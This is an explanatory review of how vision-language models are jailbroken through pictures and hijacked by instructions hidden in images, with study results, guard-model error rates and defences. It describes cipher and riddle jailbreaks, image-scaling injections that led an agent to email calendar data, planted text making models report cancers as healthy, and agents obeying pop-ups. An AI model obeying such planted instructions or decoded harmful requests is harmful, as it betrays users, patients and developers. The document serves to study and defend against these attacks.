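| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73% | 78% and 39% |

GPT-4o refused harmful requests drawn as plain text. None of its replies scored above 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 counts as a successful attack. But it complied with more than four fifths of the same requests when the text was disguised, so it had learned to refuse a familiar kind of picture rather than the request itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly all the requests in both forms.

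Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, report a similar pattern in three Qwen3-VL models. The models consistently refused when a picture spelled out the whole request. A more elaborate attack also used text drawn in a picture but never stated the request in one place. It succeeded 48% to 58% of the time on the HADES requests. When the researchers typed the same material and attached a blank white image, the success rate fell markedly. This is fairly direct evidence that these models refuse less readily when they have to read the text from a picture.

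### Pictures that only imply the request

The main study of indirect requests is *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, which Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They designed four attacks:

- A visual cipher replaces the words of a request with symbols and supplies a picture that explains the symbols.
- Object replacement swaps a dangerous object in a scene for a harmless one, such as a banana, and leaves surroundings that suggest the original.
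- Text replacement swaps a word on a book cover, poster or sign for a placeholder, and the rest of the picture suggests the missing word.
- A visual riddle is a picture puzzle whose answer is the forbidden concept.

An indirect request might get past a model's safety training even without a picture, so Azulay and colleagues built a text-only version of each attack to measure what the picture adds. The typed cipher uses nonsense words and a typed key. The control for both replacement attacks is a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces a dangerous one. The typed riddles describe the puzzles in words.

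The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tested six models with up to five attempts per request. Three language models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, graded every reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority grade was used, or the lowest grade if all three disagreed. An attack succeeded if at least one attempt produced full compliance. The table lists the success rate for the typed version first, then for the picture version.

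| Model | Cipher | Replaced objects | Replaced text | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | picture only: 6.3% |
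| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |

### Is there a gap between text and pictures?

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to the same intent expressed in a picture. Their leading example is the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the picture version succeeded almost four times as often as the typed one. None of the other five models showed nearly as large a difference. On GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 8.2%, which is four more requests out of 159, three of them about misinformation.

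Overall, the picture and text versions in the table succeeded about equally often. The picture version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons, and the average success rate was 38.7% with pictures and 38.3% with text. Typed riddles succeeded more often than picture riddles on all five models that received both.

Attacks succeeded much more often with pictures in some cases and with typed text in others. Replacing objects or text in pictures more than doubled the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and replacing text raised it by 19 to 22 points on the two Qwen models. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 26 points higher for typed sentences than for pictures with replaced text. It is also unclear how replaced text was scored, because the appendix on this attack counts partial compliance as a success and the main text does not. If only the picture version was scored this leniently, its lead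 is overstated in four of the 11 comparisons that pictures won.

In many of the failed attacks, the model misunderstood the request and described the picture or answered some other question. Haiku refused 95.2% of the typed ciphers and misunderstood 0.6%, while it refused 45.8% of the picture ciphers and misunderstood 37.2%. Excluding misunderstandings, Haiku complied fully with about 21% of picture ciphers and 4% of typed ones, so the picture did make it less likely to refuse a request it had decoded.

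The same calculation gives a different result for riddles. Haiku misunderstood 67.8% of the picture riddles and 37.1% of the typed ones. Excluding those it misunderstood, it complied with 17% of the picture riddles and 35% of the typed ones, so misunderstanding explains only part of the difference. Qwen3-VL-235B complied with 56% of the picture riddles and 55% of the typed ones after the same exclusion, so misunderstanding explains all of the difference for this model. These figures are rough, because a model can refuse a suspicious puzzle without having solved it.

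Azulay and colleagues warn that the attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting pictures. That is plausible for the riddles, but a model that decodes a request correctly is also more likely to recognise that it should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 14.5% of the picture ciphers, compared with 97.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, and it seems unlikely that Pro, the more capable model, was unable to read them.

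Two of the three judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also test subjects and graded their own replies, though neither could decide a case alone. All three agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 gradings. Only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and compliance. The most common disagreement was between misunderstanding and compliance (221 cases), so the panel was least reliable on the distinction that matters most for the riddles.

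The rates also depend on the number of attempts. Haiku's 40.9% on the picture cipher comes from five tries with different symbols, and its rate on a single try was 15.1%. For the riddles, the researchers tried every combination of the candidate puzzles they had made for a request and counted the best outcome. The riddle rates can therefore be compared with each other but not with the rest of the table.

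The older FigStep attack succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Haiku, more than any of the four new picture attacks, and on 33.0% with a single try. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same company and generation, complied with 1% of requests in the test by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues. The two tests used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Good results for a company's larger model evidently don't guarantee good results for its smaller one.

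Azulay and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the Qwen3-VL models. In the 8-billion-parameter version, they converted the vectors of the middle layers into word predictions. When a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one in the picture, words for the dangerous object still scored high in the later layers, so the model had inferred it from the surroundings. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the internal signal associated with refusal almost disappeared for such pictures. The model may therefore work out what the picture implies without triggering a refusal. But the signal was also weak for the typed sentences with a replaced word, which suggests that the indirect wording is as much a cause as the picture.

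### Which property of a picture matters

The attacks differ in many ways, so comparing their success rates can't show why a picture works. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues kept the harmful instruction identical and changed the picture around it. Before querying any model, they measured how much information each image contained, how well it compressed, how closely it matched the request, and whether its parts were photographs or generated scenes. They attributed a difference in success to one of these properties only if the others were the same.

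The first test was whether the picture affected compliance. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests when they were sent as plain text, none when they came with an unrelated harmless image, and 28.4% when the image came from an attack called CS-DJ, which combines drawn text with a grid of distracting pictures.

Only one property, the picture's relevance to the request, passed the test, and only on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers filled the grid with generated scenes related to the request, then swapped the scenes so that every request got one made for a different request. The images still had the same layout and origin, and nearly the same information content. Success fell by 11.9 points, from about 23% to 11%. When they swapped scenes only between requests in the same category of harm, it fell by 8.9 points. A related picture therefore makes this model more likely to comply, which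 fits what Liu and colleagues had suspected in 2023.

The swapped scenes still showed harmful subjects, so an off-topic picture of violence might make the model more cautious, rather than a related picture making it less cautious. Unrelated ordinary photographs gave a success rate of about 14%, close to the 11% for the swapped scenes, which counts against this explanation. But the photographs also differed from the generated scenes in other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule it out.

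The effect was not statistically significant on the other four models. The experiment could detect only differences of at least about 6 to 10 points, so smaller effects may exist. The scores are also uncertain because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with human graders on 20% of replies, and another automatic judge typically differed from it by about 10 points, nearly as much as the effect.

The number of distracting pictures made no measurable difference. On Gemma 3 4B, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time with one distinct picture in the grid, 46.0% with three and 45.4% with nine. An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show a rise of 46 points as the grid grew, but the researchers then noticed that the drawn text was missing from the smaller grids. A seemingly trivial difference in padding and borders was associated with a 19-point gap on the same model. Researchers who compare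 whole attacks may well attribute the effects of such incidental details to the idea behind the attack.

### Filters that check what users send

Safety training that includes images can teach a model to refuse more harmful requests made through pictures. A company can also add a guard model, a separate model that classifies material as safe or unsafe. Guard models can check what users send, what the main model replies, or both.

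Some guard models are poor at judging pictures without any text. *SingGuard* (2026) compares them by their F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that are really unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe images that the guard flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.1875 on violent images and 0.0025 on images of weapons, on a scale where a perfect guard scores 1. If it raised no false alarms, a score of 0.0025 would mean that it caught about one weapon image in 800. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model acting as a guard, averaged 0.7787 over six sets of images. Llama Guard's low scores may partly reflect a different rule about what is unsafe, since many services allow a photograph of a gun.

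An attacker can leave the weapon out of the picture, so a better weapon detector would not solve the problem. The scene with the banana contains nothing that a filter for dangerous objects should flag, and each part of a riddle is harmless on its own. To catch these requests, a filter would have to make the same inference as the main model, so it would need to be more capable and therefore more expensive.

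Chen, Xu and colleagues tested input filters against their own attack. OpenAI's Moderation API, which accepts both text and images, did not reduce the success rate on any of the three Qwen3-VL models. GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons about the input before giving a verdict, did somewhat better. Its 7-billion-parameter version lowered the success rate from 52.67% to 43.47% on Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 57.60% to 54.27% on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

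Simple statistics don't help detect attack images either. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to recognise the parts of these images by their information content and compressed file size, but ordinary photographs had similar values.

### Filters that check the reply

A filter on replies can work regardless of whether the user typed the request, drew it or hid it in a riddle, because a successful attack usually ends in readable harmful text, which a classifier trained only on text can examine. Azulay and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most of the replies in which a model had complied with a request written in a visual cipher, and rarely flagged refusals.

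This is encouraging for such a small model, but the test covered only one of the four attacks, and refusals are an easy kind of harmless reply to recognize. A filter in a real product also has to let through medical answers, security advice and history essays about war, all of which look more like harmful replies than refusals do.

A text-only filter can miss harm that depends on the picture. "The bottle on the left" may be a helpful answer or a dangerous one, depending on the photograph and the question. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares text-only guard models, which receive just the words, with multimodal ones, which also receive the image. A multimodal guard could catch such a reply, but it would have to interpret the picture correctly. An attacker might also ask the model to disguise its reply, which the filter would then need to decode.

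### How often filters are wrong

Detecting harmful replies is still far from reliable in general tests. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports average scores of 74.98% on text and 70.58% on images for its guard model, which has 7 billion parameters. The guard model scored higher than Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters.

False alarms matter as much as misses, because most replies are harmless. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If a company blocked every flagged reply, then out of 100,000 replies it would block 90 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless replies for every harmful one.

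Some guards wrongly flag far more than 2% of difficult harmless inputs. *Omni-UBench* (2026) paired harmless questions with wording that resembled known jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of these inputs and MiMo-V2.5 15%, particularly when they combined text with visuals. In another test, the researchers replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler. The guard MultiGuard still flagged 77% of the inputs and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B 87%, so both were apparently reacting to the form of the input. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless questions paired with a blank image may have a similar cause.

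Nvidia's guard model does better on ordinary pictures. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the company's own paper, reports few false alarms on exam questions and science diagrams, but more on scanned documents, which are among the images businesses most often need a model to read. Speed is less of an obstacle, since the guard checked text alone in about 33 milliseconds and an image with text in 76, compared with 118 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

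Attackers can also cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make four vision guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, classify safe inputs as unsafe. Such an attack could make a service reject its customers' harmless pictures. If the company loosened its filter in response, more harmful requests would get through.

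## Instructions placed in images that an assistant reads for its user

In October 2023 Riley Goodside, an early user of GPT-4V, hid an instruction in an image that looked like a blank white square. He wrote it in off-white letters that the model could read but people couldn't see. When he uploaded the image and asked what was written on it, GPT-4V followed the instruction, replying that it didn't know and that the cosmetics chain Sephora was holding a 10% off sale. According to DailyAI, he presented the square as a background image for web pages. On a real page, the user wouldn't know the letters were there, and the reply could contain something more harmful than an advertisement.

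*Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects this example and a more harmful one by Johann Rehberger, a security specialist. Rehberger began a private conversation with GPT-4V and uploaded a cartoon of a robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model followed them and put a summary of the conversation into the web address of an image in its reply. When ChatGPT tried to load that image from Rehberger's server, the server received the summary as part of the request. Rehberger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in April 2023, and the company began to block it in December, according to an update by Willison (2023).

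In both demonstrations, the researchers attacked only themselves. The same images become indirect prompt injections when a stranger plants them in material that an assistant reads for someone else. The Decoder describes a résumé in which Daniel Feldman hid text the same way. Such a résumé could mislead an employer who uses a model to sort applications.

### Why the model can't just ignore text in pictures

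Willison argues that language models are gullible, and have to be, because they are useful only if they follow instructions. In 2023, he considered the problem of separating good instructions from bad ones intractable.

Users often want an assistant to act on text in a picture. Someone might photograph a handwritten to-do list and ask the assistant to enter it in a calendar, or send a screenshot of an error message that names the command needed to fix the error. Because the user's request arrives as text tokens and the picture as visual tokens, developers could train the model to follow only instructions in the text tokens, but it would then fail at both tasks. The model instead has to judge whether the user would want it to act on the text in the picture, and it can judge wrongly.

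This judgement is also harder with images. When software passes a web page to a model as text, it can at least mark where the page begins and ends. A screenshot may contain the user's own document, a shop's buttons, an advertisement and a stranger's message, all in one grid of patches that doesn't record who wrote which part.

People and security software are also more likely to miss the instruction. A person can't see letters that differ from their background by only a few brightness levels out of 255, but the vision encoder receives those levels as numbers and may well pick out the letters. Programs that scan email for suspicious instructions look for characters, but an image file contains only colour values. They would first have to convert the image to text, and might not find the same words as the model.

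### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

A user who inspects every pixel of an image can still miss an instruction if the model receives a different version. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, presents images that look harmless at full size but show readable instructions after software shrinks them for the model.

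Shrinking a picture can change it completely because the software computes each new pixel from a limited sample of the old ones. For example, black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, look grey from a normal distance. A program that halves the width by keeping every second column will keep only the black stripes or only the white ones, so the grey area turns solid black or white. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples capture a repeating pattern reliably only if there are more than two per repetition, and this program takes only one.

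Most programs use smoother methods, which compute each new pixel $y_k$ as a weighted average of old pixels $x_j$:

$$y_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j$$

The weights $w_{kj}$ are usually unequal, so some of the original pixels affect the small image far more than others. A person looking at the full-size picture cannot tell which ones. An attacker who knows the weights can change mainly the influential pixels and leave the rest of the picture nearly unchanged.

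TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Early image classifiers required pictures of one fixed size, so researchers studied attacks on the shrinking step. Newer models accept more sizes, but the products around them often still shrink the image. Programs weight pixels differently when shrinking, so Trail of Bits first had to work out each product's method by sending it test patterns.

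The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, the Gemini API, Google's developer site Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image even though the model received the small one. The command-line tool showed no preview.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the harm on the command-line tool, which the researchers had connected to Zapier, a service that links programs such as calendars and email. When a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture, Gemini followed the instructions that appeared in the shrunken copy and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the default settings for the Zapier connection approved every action in advance, so the leak depended on those settings as much as on the hidden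 text. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attack succeeded.

The report includes no reply from Google or Genspark. Google did comment that summer on a different flaw in the command-line tool, involving instructions in ordinary text. SC Media quotes the company as saying that the tool's security centred on sandboxing (running commands in an isolated part of the computer) and that users who turned this off saw a permanent warning. Tracebit, the firm that found the flaw, pointed out that the tool ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox probably wouldn't have prevented the calendar leak, because the data left through a service the user had deliberately connected.

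Trail of Bits recommends that products stop shrinking images and instead limit the size of uploads. The model would then receive the same image the user sees, but many phone photographs would be too large to upload. If a product must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the exact version the model receives. A user who looked at this preview would see the text hidden in this attack, but not Goodside's off-white letters.

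The researchers advise against simply switching to a shrinking method that seems harder to exploit, because the attack isn't limited to the methods they tested. Other automatic changes to a file may create similar gaps. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio conversion and dithering, which imitates colours with patterns of dots. The researchers mainly recommend never letting text in an image trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

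### Tumours that the model reports as healthy tissue

A planted instruction can do harm even when the assistant has no access to email or files. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer that looked highly suspicious. The set included three each of liver CT scans, liver MRI scans, liver ultrasound scans, melanoma photographs, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue samples. The models described each image with and without a planted instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

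The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in a separate image sent just before it. The letters were large and clear in some images and tiny or very faint in others. Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 attacks in all on the four models that could name the organ in at least half the images. They left out Gemini 1.5 because it refused to process radiology images.

| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack | Published attack success rate |
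|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The published success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers, so Reka Core looks less vulnerable than GPT-4o only because it missed more cancers without the attack. Of the cancers each model would otherwise have reported, the attack hid about 86% for both GPT-4o and Reka Core, about 54% for Claude 3 Opus, and about 48% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

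Faint letters worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the cancers when the letters were clear but only 14% when they were faint, which is below its miss rate without any attack. It probably couldn't read the faint letters. If so, better vision could make a model easier to attack with text that people can't see.

These models date from 2024 and missed 17% to 41% of obvious cancers even without interference, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. The attacker would also have to alter the image before it reached the model, perhaps at an outside clinic or through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could instead edit the tumour out of the scan, but adding a line of text takes much less skill, and the same line works on any scan.

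Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies. The questions included whether the clip showed bleeding, a polyp or a surgical sponge. The table gives the share of correct answers when false text appeared briefly at the start of the video, throughout the video, or in the typed prompt instead.

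| Model | No attack | In the video, briefly | In the video, throughout | In the typed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% | 45% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% | 21% |

False text did about as much damage when typed in the prompt as when shown throughout the video. Images are therefore dangerous here mainly because people and scanners are less likely to notice the text, not because these models give more weight to pictures than to words.

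In another test on bleeding, a false notice of "No bleeding detected" lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding from 100% to 77%. A false report of bleeding lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the false notice as information from the endoscope, it misled o4-mini-high as often as the obvious version, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 93% accurate. Each of these tests used only ten clips.

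A notice that there is no bleeding is a false statement rather than an instruction. Training a model to disobey text in images would not necessarily protect it, because real surgical displays contain readings that the model should use. The model would have to check the notice against the rest of the picture to resist this attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the two didn't match.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these intermediate answers worse too, so the researchers conclude that it disrupts perception and doesn't merely override the verdict. But the models wrote the intermediate answers after reading the false text and may have fitted them to it. Asking for these steps didn't reliably improve accuracy under attack, which rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-VL but fell from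 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high.

### InkJect

In July 2026 the Israeli security company DeepKeep announced an attack it calls InkJect. In a press release, DeepKeep (2026) says the attack works on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository and waits for a developer to ask a model to build something from that repository. In DeepKeep's example, a developer asked for a simple information page. Without telling the developer, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker control of the site.

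DeepKeep says the models would refuse the same instruction in plain text, and that distorted lettering got past scanners that convert images to text. Both claims are plausible. GPT-4o similarly refused harmful requests drawn in pictures when the lettering was plain, and mostly complied when it was disguised. In the surgical tests, however, typed text worked as well as text in the video, so the gap DeepKeep claims between text and images may depend on how much training a model has had against typed injections.

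InkJect is best treated as a credible warning about coding assistants, because the evidence is too thin to show how often they fail. DeepKeep's press release says that success rates varied between models, but it doesn't give the rates or say how many times DeepKeep ran the test. IT-Online repeated the release without testing the attack itself. DeepKeep also sells protection against such attacks, and it exaggerates the novelty of its work by claiming that little more than a single academic paper deals with this kind of attack. Clusmann and colleagues had published a paper on it more than a year earlier, and there were others. DeepKeep says that it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but the release includes no response from either.

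### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer looks at a new screenshot after almost every action, and each screenshot can contain text from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions without breaking into a website, by sending an email or chat message, buying an advertisement or writing a product description. The agent will read them if its task leads there. It may also be logged in to the user's accounts and able to open files, so it can carry out the instructions. The user has probably stopped watching, since the agent is meant to save them that effort.

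*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions in 306 cases on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a Messenger chat and an email inbox. In each case, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest glasses, but a pop-up, chat message or email on the page contained instructions to do something else, such as deleting files, sending messages or uploading bank details. A person would have seen most of these instructions easily, so the attacks depend on the user not watching the screen rather than on hidden text.

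Two of the eight agents ran on Anthropic's computer-use system, which works from screenshots and gives the model access to the whole machine. The other six could use only a web browser. The table shows how often each agent completed the planted task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
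| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
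| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Cao and colleagues' headline figure for agents with access to the whole computer is 51%, but this is Sonnet 3.5's rate on Messenger, and the published percentages imply that it rests on only 13 cases. Over all 219 cases, Sonnet 3.5 completed about 13% of the planted tasks and Sonnet 3.7 about 30%. Sonnet 3.7, the newer model, was less cautious. On Booking.com, it recognised the attack and declined to act in 16.7% of cases, compared with 64.4% for Sonnet 3.5.

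The browser results are weaker evidence about images, because the planted text was also in the code of each page, where the browser agents could read it. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, has rates close to the others'. So the benchmark shows that agents obey strangers' instructions, but not that they obey them more readily in a screenshot. Agents that rely on screenshots are more exposed mainly because a filter that checks only text doesn't protect them.

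Agents were more likely to attempt a planted task that resembled their real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67% of the time when it had to reply to emails, but 16.67% of the time when it only had to summarise them. An agent that is already writing messages can mistake a planted request to send something for part of its job. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the browser agents attempted the planted task in at least 94.7% of the BBC cases, where the user had asked only for a summary of the news. In those cases the instruction came in a pop-up, which an agent may treat as a step it has to complete to reach the page.

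An agent can be attacked partway through a task as well as at the start. Cao and colleagues placed the instruction in either the first screenshot or a later one, and the attack worked both ways on both Claude models. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late instructions and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, was also vulnerable but wasn't capable enough to finish the planted tasks. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the same vulnerability could now do more harm. The newest model in the test was GPT-5, from 2025, and the rates don't carry over to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

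### What Anthropic's safeguards changed

Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and adds a separate layer of protection to its computer-use system. Cao and colleagues credit these measures with keeping the attack success rate below 60% on every platform, while the rate for unprotected browser agents was often close to 100%. Sonnet 3.7 allows a closer comparison because it ran in both systems. It presumably had any resistance learned from training in both, so the extra layer is one of the main differences between them.

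On the three websites, Sonnet 3.7 completed 17% to 37% of the planted tasks with the extra layer and 97% to 100% without it. On email the rates were almost equal, and on Messenger the agent completed more of the planted tasks with the layer (46.2%) than without it (16.7%). The tasks also differed between the two versions. Those given to the agent with the layer required access to the computer, such as finding a file, and may have been harder to complete or more obviously suspicious. The layer may well have helped against pop-ups, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, and there is no sign that it helped with messages.

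A warning in the system prompt reduced the success rate for some combinations of model and website and increased it for others.

### Which defences hold up

Training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, and it requires nothing from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the surgical attacks much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google lists training on attacks among Gemini's defences against prompt injection. In the cancer study, a reminder to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. But even if a model resists 99% of planted instructions, an instruction on a web page read by 10,000 people's agents will work on about 100 of them.

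A detector has to find the instruction before the model acts on it. A scanner that reads the text in images will miss letters it can't decipher, and it must distinguish a malicious instruction from the many harmless ones on an ordinary screen. A second model could do this, but the same instruction may mislead it too. Clusmann and colleagues had a supervisor model check the image for malicious content and correct the first model's answer, but this didn't significantly help any of the four models. Cao and colleagues propose a guard model that checks whether each action fits the user's request. This seems more promising if the guard receives only the request and the proposed action, because the planted text then can't reach it directly.

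User confirmation would have stopped the calendar leak if the tool had shown what it was about to send and to whom. Confirmation works badly when requests come too often, since a person who has approved 40 clicks in a row is unlikely to read the next one. It therefore makes most sense for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data, paying or deleting files. The request also has to come from the software rather than the model, or a planted instruction could change its wording.

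Limiting what the agent can do is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. In VPI-Bench, 71.6% of the planted tasks required access to the user's computer, so an agent confined to a browser couldn't have completed them. Cao and colleagues suggest that operating systems should distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent. But limits are hard to set when the task needs the same permission as the attack. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages and send replies, and a planted instruction to send something uses those same abilities. The developer could allow it to reply only to the original sender, but that sender may be the attacker.

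Neither confirmation nor limits help when the harm lies in the answer itself, as when the model wrongly reports a scan as healthy, because there is no action for the software to block. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that doctors check critical decisions themselves, but this protects the patient only if the doctor examines the scan and not just the model's description.

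## What a model can work out from an ordinary photograph

A model can work out more from a photograph than its owner meant to reveal, such as which neighbourhood someone lives in. It can also misread an image, for example by wrongly telling a patient that a scan looks normal. Both can happen when nobody has tampered with the image and the model behaves as its developer trained it to.

### What OpenAI tested in 2023

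OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report that came with GPT-4V, covers most of the concerns developers still face. More than a thousand people tried the model before its release. About 20% of the prompts OpenAI sampled were requests for a general description or explanation, including questions such as "where is this?" and "who is this?".

OpenAI tested the model by asking it to name people in photographs. It used photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and of its own employees to represent private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%.

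A second concern was that the model would guess someone's character or job from their appearance. When a tester asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, its reply included comments about body weight. The released version refused every such request in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI also measured how well the model solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, but the card gives no score. The model usually could not tell where a photograph was taken more precisely than the city, so OpenAI thought someone was less likely to be able to find a person using the model alone.

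Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V could answer the same question about a medical image correctly one time and incorrectly the next. It also mixed up left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the picture. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use.

### o3 and the guessing game of April 2025

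OpenAI's remark about cities was out of date within two years. In April 2025 the company released o3 and o4-mini, which could zoom in on, crop and rotate a picture while reasoning. BGR (2025) soon reported that users were sharing examples of ChatGPT working out where photographs had been taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) tried this with one of his own photographs. He first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory, because the model would otherwise use information from his earlier conversations. Some of the examples users shared may have benefited from such information.

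Willison (2025) summarises a more careful test by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where Google Street View images were taken. o3 guessed closer than Patterson in only two of five rounds, but those two guesses were so close that it narrowly won on points. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into the image files, and o3 detected that coordinates in suburban Bangkok did not match a scene from the coffee-growing Andes.

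Five rounds are too few to establish who is better. But the test shows that deleting a photograph's GPS data, which is common privacy advice, doesn't hide the location from a model that can recognise the scene. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models don't receive an image's metadata through the API, so any location a model gives there must come from the picture or the accompanying text.

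### Five hundred photographs from California

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models locate the kind of picture people post online. (Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as their address.) They took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California and staged over 100 scenes, including selfies. They asked 13 models for the address. For comparison, they recruited 268 people online who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photographs.

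The last column of the table uses a threshold from California's privacy law, which treats a location as "precise" if it places a person within 1,850 feet (564 metres).

| | Gave a usable address | Median error of those answers | Within 564 m, share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
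| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |

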